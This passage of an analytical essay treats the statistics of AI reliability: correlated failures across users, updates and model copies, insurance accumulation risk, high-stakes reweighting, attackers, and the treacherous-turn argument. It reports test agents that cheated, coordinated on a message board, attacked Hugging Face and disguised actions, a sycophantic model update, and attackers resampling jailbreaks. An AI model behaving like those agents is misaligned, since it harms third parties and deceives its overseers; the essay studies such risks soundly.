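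Uneven use makes this worse. If 15% of our million users send 90% of the billion queries, as in Alibaba's business record, then 150,000 heavy users send 900 million queries but supply only about 1.5 million effective trials. The light users supply several times as many effective trials, but from only a tenth of the traffic. If heavy users are mostly programs and light users mostly people, the light users' record provides little evidence about the other nine tenths.

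The formula comes from the variance of an estimated failure rate, and a clean record has no failures from which to estimate a rate. The formula still gives a safe bound, because a standard inequality shows that a user's chance of at least one failure is at least about p times that user's effective number of trials, however much failure probabilities vary between users. This bound is often too cautious. If the users' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, a thousand clean queries from one user at ρ = 0.1 are worth about 43 trials rather than the ten the formula gives.

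Choosing ρ is the harder problem. A developer can't tell from a record without failures whether failures cluster. They can measure ρ for common mistakes, but catastrophes may cluster differently. For example, someone planning an attack may ask fifty related questions, and a model that helps with one may well help with the rest, while a freak error may happen only once.

### The same users, new users and the next model

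Grouping reduces the evidence only for claims that go beyond the groups already observed, such as claims about new users. Suppose the same million users send another billion queries of the same kinds. Failure probability may vary between users, but each user's stays the same across both sets of queries, and the chance of a clean record depends only on the average over these users. All billion observed queries therefore count as evidence, and the bound is again 3 in a billion.

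All of one model's queries can also form a single group. For a claim about the next model, the unit of exposure is the model, so the current model's queries count for at most 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ reflects how much models differ from one another.

Suppose most models never cause a certain kind of disaster, but a bad minority cause it once in a million queries. Then ρ is about one in a million, and a model that has answered a trillion queries without a disaster counts as at most a million trials. The trillion queries show that this model isn't one of the bad ones, but they are little evidence of how common bad models are. If a developer has released ten models without a disaster, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the models it produces in this way are bad, which is the same bound that any ten clean trials would give.

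### Failures that come in runs

Successive queries can also depend on each other, as successive demands on an aircraft's control systems do in violent weather. A program that corrupts its own memory may keep failing until someone restarts it. In the first of their two papers on dependent tests, Salako and Zhao describe such runs of failures with a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are x, the probability of failure on any one demand, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the demands are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster.

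For the overall failure probability to stay at x, the chance that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A clean run of n demands requires a success on the first demand, with probability 1 − x, and then n − 1 further successes, each following a success. The chance of a clean record is therefore

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

When λ = x, this becomes the familiar (1 − x)^n. When λ = 1, it is simply 1 − x, however long the run. Take a system that fails once in 10,000 demands and give it 30,000 tests, about the number that the rule of three would require to rule it out:

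| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of 30,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to rule the system out at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (λ = x) | 5% | 30,000 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 3 million |
| 1 | 99.99% | No number is enough |

The average failure rate is the same in every row. At λ = 0.9, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, so bursts begin a tenth as often and a tester is much more likely to miss them all. If λ is below 1, more tests still help, because each burst ends and a new one can start. By contrast, a user whose failure probability never changes counts for at most 1/ρ independent trials, however many queries that user sends.

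Queries to a chatbot depend on each other mainly within one conversation, or within one series of actions by an AI agent, because consecutive queries to the server usually come from different users. A billion queries in 100 million conversations therefore count as at least 100 million independent trials, even if a model that fails once in a conversation keeps failing until the end. This assumes that the conversations don't share a cause of failure, such as a faulty update.

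### Why more clean tests can lower confidence

An assessor seldom knows λ. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a prior probability for every combination of x and λ, and few people could justify all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few prior beliefs. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

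In Salako and Zhao's second paper, the calculation for a clean record rests on two beliefs. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal, ε. The assessor also gives probability φ to positive correlation between tests. The aim is to show that the failure probability is below a less demanding limit, b. After n clean tests, the lowest confidence that these beliefs allow is very nearly

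θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

The first term in the denominator represents a system that meets the engineering goal. The second and third represent systems that only just miss the limit. In the second, the tests are independent. In the third, they are perfectly correlated, so after one success the system always succeeds. The first two terms shrink as clean tests accumulate, but the third doesn't depend on n.

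Salako and Zhao use a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, which was the target for a secondary safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. In one example the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software meets an engineering goal of no more than one failure in 100,000 demands. The table applies the formula to those beliefs plus a 5% suspicion of positive correlation. In its last column the goal is zero failures, so the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software has no faults.

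| Clean tests | Certain that tests are independent | 5% suspicion of correlation | 5% suspicion, software may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

Confidence in the middle column rises, peaks at about 36,000 tests and then falls toward zero. In their first paper, Salako and Zhao prove that this happens for any smooth prior on the failure probability, as long as the assessor assigns any probability above zero to positive correlation. Suspecting negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, has almost no effect.

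The worst-case prior treats even good software as failing once in 100,000 demands. Such software would pass a million independent tests only about once in 22,000 attempts, while flawed software with perfectly correlated tests would pass them 99.99% of the time. After a million clean tests, the cautious assessor should therefore suspect a problem with the testing. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been too easy, or that the procedure for checking the answers may have missed failures.

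Even a slight doubt about independence can greatly weaken the evidence. In another of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the software's failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound is one in ten, about two thousand times higher.

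These results depend on the worst prior the beliefs allow, which puts the whole 5% suspicion on a system just over the limit whose tests are perfectly correlated. If the assessor could rule out values of λ above about 0.9 in the example, confidence would never collapse, because the flawed system would then also become less and less likely to pass. In a chat service, λ is very unlikely to be close to 1 across strangers' conversations unless something affects the whole record, such as missed failures.

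Salako and Zhao also show that the result is less severe if the assessor allows that the software might have no faults. Fault-free software passes any number of tests, so the first term no longer shrinks. In the last column, confidence levels off near θ/(θ + φ), or 94%. More clean tests can't raise it further, because the assessor can't use them to distinguish fault-free software from flawed software whose tests are perfectly correlated. Telling these apart requires another kind of evidence.

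Whether this helps with AI depends on the type of failure. Salako and Zhao say that driving software can't be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Language models also make ordinary mistakes every day. A failure probability of zero is more plausible for a particular catastrophe. For example, a model that lacks the knowledge to design a pathogen can't provide a design, though this argument weakens as models gain knowledge. The probability doesn't have to be exactly zero, because the first term hardly shrinks as long as ε is far below 1/n. For a record of a billion queries, the assessor would therefore need good reason to believe, before looking at the record, that the failure probability is far below one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of prior belief very hard to justify.

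A few failures can help an assessor gain confidence in a system, because a mix of failures and successes means its tests can't be perfectly correlated. Enough later successes can then bring that confidence close to certainty. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with a fleet of driverless cars. But each additional failure greatly increases the number of failure-free miles the fleet needs, and no amount of driving helps if the assessor's initial suspicion of correlation is too strong.

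Developers of language models see many ordinary failures, which shows that queries aren't perfectly correlated for those failures and that someone is detecting at least some of them. The Klotz model treats all failures as one kind, however, so it can't show how much of this applies to catastrophes. It also links each outcome only to the previous one, and its two parameters are fixed, so it can't represent an update that adds a fault halfway through the record.

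## Failures that hit many copies of a model at once

The Klotz model follows a single stream of queries, but a deployed model serves thousands of streams at once from copies running on many servers. A single cause can make many of these copies fail together, which engineers call a correlated failure. This can happen when copies receive the same input, when the developer has just updated all of them, when something changes in their surroundings, or when they influence one another. Since April 2025, an update, a power cut and a shared message board have each made many copies of an AI system fail at the same time.

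### The same weights and the same input

Every copy of a program has the same design faults, so the copies tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this matters when one program backs up another. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on x. An engineer picks two of the programs at random and runs both on the same input, drawn from the operational profile.

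On any given input the programs fail independently, because the engineer picked them independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ(x), which is the failure probability of one program picked at random. The last step is just the definition of variance. A variance can't be negative, so a pair can never do better than p² on average, and it does that well only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. In practice some inputs are harder than others, and two programmers who have never met will both tend to get the hard ones wrong.

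Eckhardt and Lee analyzed separately written programs, but their algebra also applies to copies of one model if the model's failure probability on each input, q(x), replaces θ(x). Two copies given the same input x have identical weights and sample their outputs independently, so both fail with probability q(x)². Suppose the model's overall failure probability p is 10⁻⁶ because it always fails on one input in a million and never fails on any other. Both copies then fail with probability 10⁻⁶ × 1² = 10⁻⁶, so the second copy adds no protection. Squaring p would give 10⁻¹², which is a million times too low.

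If the failures are partly random, the answer is in between. In the table, p is always one in a million, but the number of "bad" inputs on which the failures are concentrated varies.

| Chance of failure on a bad input | Bad inputs per million | Two copies both fail | Ten copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ (all inputs alike) | 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

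The chance of failure on a bad input also affects how many people that input can hurt. Suppose a million AI assistants read the same marketing email, and the model mishandles that email one time in ten. About 100,000 assistants will fail, though a developer who knew only that the model's average failure rate was one in a million would have expected one failure.

A billion independently drawn queries without a failure would show that inputs triggering a shared failure made up no more than about 30 in a billion of past traffic. That would limit the risk but not remove it, because we still wouldn't know how many copies will receive the next such input on the same day.

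### Whether different models help

A hospital could use another developer's model as its backup. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, this helps only to the extent that different inputs are hard for the two models.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defense system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been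 run on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence may overstate the benefit of backups, not that backups are useless.

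In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the agents used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

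Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. Single programs averaged 387 failures, compared with 131 for groups. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173.

A majority vote reduces failures on inputs that most versions handle correctly and increases them on inputs that most versions get wrong. If three versions each fail independently on an input with probability 0.1, the majority fails with probability 0.028, but if each fails with probability 0.6, the majority fails with probability 0.648. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model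 was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Without an answer key, a user might not know which model is best, and a vote could still beat the one they would have picked.

Larger samples also show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM (33% if they chose at random) and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard (13% at random). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had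 different designs, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the reliability gained by voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. With twelve models and 224 problems, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected under independence, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

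The formula for effective sample size converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models on estimation questions. Thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent answers. Answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them are equivalent to 1.1. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

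Pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, because a mistake in the answer key or overly strict automatic grading would also make every model look wrong at once. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which compared six laboratories' models on 41 questions, a provisional regrading lowered the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.21.

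Choosing very different models reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ranked 703 pairs of models by similarity, measured by how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten the other's. On a scale of shared wrong answers where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086.

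None of these studies measured catastrophes, and models' failures might overlap more or less in catastrophes than on exam questions. But a hospital can't multiply two models' failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail. The pooled clean records of several companies' models also probably represent fewer independent models than you would expect from the number of companies.

### One update reaches everyone

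A developer can change every copy of a model within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The next day, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the older version back and that paying users would have it later that day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the new behavior probably reached a very large number of them in about four days.

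Use of ChatGPT before April 25 gave no warning of the sycophancy in that day's GPT-4o update, because people were using an earlier version of the model. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a forum post that summarizes the company's account, offline tests and a small live trial of the update also looked good, though expert testers had said the model "felt slightly off".

For faults that arrive with updates, the unit of exposure is the update. Suppose each update has the same independent chance of adding a serious fault. After fifty updates without one, a developer could be 95% confident that this chance is below about 6%, however many billions of messages each version handled. At two updates a month, lowering the bound to 1% would take about twelve years without a serious fault. This calculation assumes that a small change to the model's instructions is as risky as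 a newly trained model. A developer could count the two kinds of update separately, but would then have fewer of each.

Developers can limit the damage by giving an update to 1% of users first. A fault then reaches a hundredth as many people, and the other 99% serve as a comparison group. This works only for failures that appear quickly and change something the developer measures. OpenAI's live trial was a small release like this, and its results were positive, possibly because people like flattery. A fault with a rare trigger, such as a particular date, would also go undetected if the trial ended before the trigger occurred.

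### An outside event triggers every copy

Copies of a model can fail together even when nobody has changed them. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, though it was unclear how many were on the road. Some of the taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

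Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before going, according to the company in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

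A single car could probably have coped with a dark traffic light on any other day, but all the cars depended on Waymo's limited capacity to answer their requests. Suppose Waymo could answer 500 requests an hour. At 400 requests an hour, no lasting queue would form, but at 700 the queue would grow by 200 an hour, and after three hours a new request would wait more than an hour for an answer.

A failure rate per intersection doesn't show how well the fleet copes with a citywide outage. The fleet's seven thousand successful crossings at dark signals all happened during one power cut in one city, so they count as a single trial of a citywide outage, and the fleet did badly in it.

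Chat services have shared parts too, such as the software that screens answers for dangerous content. If millions of people ask about the same emergency at once, they might overload it. The service would then either hold back unscreened answers or send them anyway, and this situation might never have come up in ordinary traffic.

### Copies that influence each other

Conversations with a chatbot are usually separate, but AI agents, which take long series of actions with software tools, can sometimes read what other agents write. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

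OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents ended up on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. On July 11, after one agent had found a way to attack Hugging Face and another had confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 took part in all. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined quickly.

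According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group's attempts to cheat on the test, and because they tended to help their "peers". One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. The group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

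About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. The incident is therefore not part of any public service's operating record.

Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that spread between them, as a simple contagion model shows. Suppose each agent has a small probability s of starting to misbehave on its own, and each misbehaving agent draws in R others on average. If R is below 1, each start leads on average to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), misbehaving agents. That is two agents at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. If R is above 1, a single start can spread until few agents are left to recruit. A developer who tests agents separately can measure s but not R. Even a billion separate chatbot conversations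 have this limitation, because R is close to zero when the copies can't communicate.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the internal model, and relied on data that OpenAI collected for them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though that model had taken part in the attack. Those copies made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had disguised, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The investigators didn't examine earlier incidents in training, anything after July 13, or whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern. Their report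 is good evidence that a large group of agents can act this way, but it can't show how often one would.

### Losses that arrive together

Suppose a million businesses use the same model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing $100,000 through its mistakes. The expected total loss is $100 million a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, about 1,000 businesses lose money each year, with a standard deviation of 32, so the total stays close to $100 million. If every loss comes from one shared failure, then on average there is no loss in 999 years out of a thousand, and in the remaining year all the businesses lose a total of $100 billion.

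With this many businesses, a correlation of only 0.01 between their losses would raise the standard deviation of the number of losses from 32 to about 3,200, more than three times the average. This follows from the variance formula behind the effective sample size.

A clean record is weak evidence against the risk of a single shared failure, because ten years without a loss would be 99% likely even if that risk existed.

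Insurers call the danger of one event causing claims on many policies accumulation risk. They manage this risk for hurricanes by limiting how many houses they insure on one stretch of coast and passing some of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. An AI model's customers can be in any country and any trade, and an insurer may not know which of its policyholders depend on the same model.

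In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for other kinds of liability cover, that would apply to almost any use of AI by the policyholder.

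These exclusions aren't direct evidence that models will fail together, because insurers also avoid risks when they have few past claims to price from or can't predict whom the courts will blame, and both are true of AI. But Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of some AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy for losses caused by chatbot errors. A limit on each policy caps what the insurer can lose on one customer, but hundreds of customers may run the same model. To cap its total loss, the insurer would have to count its policies by model, as it counts insured houses by coastline.

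## Everyday use as evidence about high-stakes use

An insurer that counted its policies by model would also need to know what each customer uses the model for. If one business has it draft newsletters and another has it approve loans, a clean record on the newsletters is poor evidence of how well it approves loans. Pooling the records would obscure the difference between the two uses, because low-stakes use supplies nearly all of the queries.

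### A sum over kinds of situation

Sort a model's queries into kinds of situation. Let w₁ be the first kind's share of everyday use and p₁ the model's failure probability on it, and so on for the other kinds. The overall failure probability is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A rare kind of query adds little to a model's overall failure probability, even if the model often fails on it. Suppose one query in ten million is high-stakes, meaning that a single failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. If the model fails on 1% of those queries and never on any others, its overall failure probability is one in a billion. A billion queries would include about 100 high-stakes ones, and the model would have a 37% chance of handling them all without a failure.

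Suppose a model has answered a billion queries without a failure, and 100 of them were high-stakes. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate across all queries is about 3 in a billion. For high-stakes queries, the bound uses only those 100 and is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is ten million times higher. The other 999,999,900 queries don't lower it unless we have a reason to think that the model fails about as often on high-stakes queries as on the rest.

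Even 100 may overstate the number of independent trials. If they divide evenly among twenty kinds of danger, each kind has had five trials, and five trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate for that kind. If a handful of users sent most of the queries, the effective number is lower still, because queries from the same user are not independent.

More traffic helps. At 3 billion messages a day, a one-in-ten-million share is 300 high-stakes messages a day, or about 110,000 a year. A year with no failures among them would lower the bound to 27 in a million, if the model stayed the same all year and someone checked how those messages turned out.

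### Reweighting and what it costs

Suppose a hospital plans to use the model for work in which half of the queries are high-stakes. An analyst can adjust the everyday record to match by weighting each query by its kind's share of hospital use divided by that kind's share of everyday use. Each high-stakes query gets a weight of 5 million and each ordinary query a weight of about one half. The weighted failure rate is a fair estimate for the hospital if the model fails on each kind of query as often there as it did in everyday use.

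The estimate is a poor one, however, because 100 queries now carry half of the total weight. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the shares in the new use, the record is worth

effective sample size = n / (v₁²/w₁ + v₂²/w₂ + …)

When the new use matches everyday use, the sum in the denominator is 1 and every query counts in full. For the hospital, the sum is 0.25 divided by one in ten million, or 2.5 million, so the billion queries count as 400.

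| High-stakes share of everyday use | High-stakes trials in a billion queries | Bound on their failure rate (95%) | Effective sample size if half of the new use is high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 40 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 3% | 400 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 26% | 40 |
| None | 0 | No bound | 0 |

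For a clean record, 400 is too high, because the formula gives 400 only if the model fails equally often in everyday and high-stakes use. If all the failures could fall in the high-stakes half, the bound on the hospital's overall failure rate is half of 3%, or 1.5%, the same bound that 200 clean trials would give.

The analyst also has to find the high-stakes queries, which is hard among a billion. Suppose a classifier catches all 100 of them but also flags one ordinary query in every 100,000 by mistake. It returns 10,100 queries, 99% of them ordinary. An analyst who counts every flagged query as high-stakes will report a bound of 0.03%, when the 100 high-stakes queries support only 3%.

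When a kind of situation never comes up in everyday use, reweighting the everyday cases can't make up for its absence. Engineers of critical systems don't expect operating experience to cover such situations. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear engineers define design basis events, which are justified worst cases such as the largest credible tsunami, and then argue that the plant would survive them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list enough of these events for AI, because the possible situations vary in so many ways. They also warn that a critical system can need orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday system, and that applying everyday methods more diligently won't provide it.

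Some high-stakes use never appears in public traffic, however large that traffic is. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, for example, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters.

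### How much everyday use is high-stakes

The one in ten million above is only an illustration, but Anthropic has published a measurement for AI agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it used Claude to classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, the individual actions that customers' programs take through its models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent.

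That 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, which is enough to estimate a failure rate. If someone had checked every one and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate of irreversible actions would have been about 4 in 10,000. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which seldom does severe harm. Some actions labeled reversible are more dangerous. For example, showing a patient's records to the wrong person can't be undone in any way that matters to the patient, whatever the classifier's label. The share of high-stakes use could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

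Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Displaying medical records to users who asked for them averaged 4.4, and moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. The highest average Anthropic lists is 6.0, for building hidden channels to steal access keys, and the company believes that many such actions are tests. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades its models order are executed. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, partly to protect privacy, which removes the rare kinds of action that a safety analyst would want to count.

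About 73% of the tool calls seemed to have a person in the loop. When a person approves an action, its success is evidence about the model and the person together, and weaker evidence about the model alone. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching software for unknown security holes.

Some kinds of high-stakes chatbot use are common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 3 billion messages a day, that is 1.5 million messages, each of them high-stakes for the person who wrote it. This kind of use provides more than enough trials, but it is difficult to find out how they ended. Requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people are presumably far rarer, and I know of no published count that could be used to calculate a bound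 for them.

Reweighting corrects only for the rarity of high-stakes inputs. It doesn't help when people choose inputs to make the model fail, or when the model behaves differently because it detects that the stakes are high.

### People who choose the input

Suppose a particular string of text makes a model drop its safeguards, and ordinary users would type it by chance once in 10¹⁵ queries. At 3 billion queries a day, that would happen about once in 900 years. The string adds almost nothing to the failure probability, and the service can run for decades with a clean record. But an attacker who searches for the string needs to find it only once, and if they publish it, thousands of people can use it the same day.

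Randomness in the answers also favors the attacker. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt only 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. An attacker can automate those attempts, making far more than a curious user who gives up after two refusals.

The risk from an attack therefore depends on whether a harmful input exists and how much effort it takes to find, not on the probability of failure on a randomly drawn demand. To assess this risk, security engineers specify the attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby call the specified attacker a design basis threat, the counterpart of the largest credible tsunami. For an AI developer, one such threat is an employee, because staff can sometimes use a version of the model that has no filters.

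Everyday traffic still provides some evidence about attacks, because any service with a billion users has thousands who try to break it. The natural unit of exposure for attacks is the attacker. If 10,000 people have each spent an hour trying to get instructions for a nerve agent and all of them failed, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10,000 people like them would succeed in an hour. This is very weak evidence about whether a government team could succeed in a year, and some successful attempts may have gone unnoticed.

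### The first critical try

In the third kind of mismatch, nobody outside the model is trying to cause a failure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined AI systems that drive cars and trucks, control military drones, and occasionally cause accidents. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, which is true for a long time. Then they build a system intelligent enough to understand that behaving well while people can still correct it is the best way to reach its goals, whatever they are. Bostrom called the point at which such a system is strong enough to stop cooperating the "treacherous turn."

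Before the turn, a hostile system leaves the same record as a friendly one. Someone who initially thought the system was 10% likely to be hostile should still think so after a trillion clean queries, because either kind of system was equally likely to produce that record.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but people must align AI, that is, give it the goals its makers intend, on the "first critical try". The critical try is the first system so capable that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned, leaving nobody to try again. Developers can train and test a system only where its mistakes are survivable, so whatever they teach it has to carry over to conditions very different from those it learned in.

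Joe Carlsmith states the argument more exactly in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). At some point, someone builds an AI that would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. Carlsmith calls this having a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, whereas before it could also depend on what the AI was unable to do. In the sum over kinds of situation, this kind's share of past use is zero.

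Carlsmith points out that a critical try isn't alarming in itself. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is one too, since nobody who drank poison would get to learn from it, but the water is almost certainly fine. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by working first in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. For Carlsmith, the core of the worry is the further claim that this won't work with AI, perhaps because an AI would actively work against attempts to learn its motives, and that claim can be false even if there is a critical try.

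He also thinks people may be able to avoid giving any single AI such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. He is less hopeful about a group of AIs that could coordinate, and even less hopeful about many AIs that seek power separately within a short period.

### Replies to the argument

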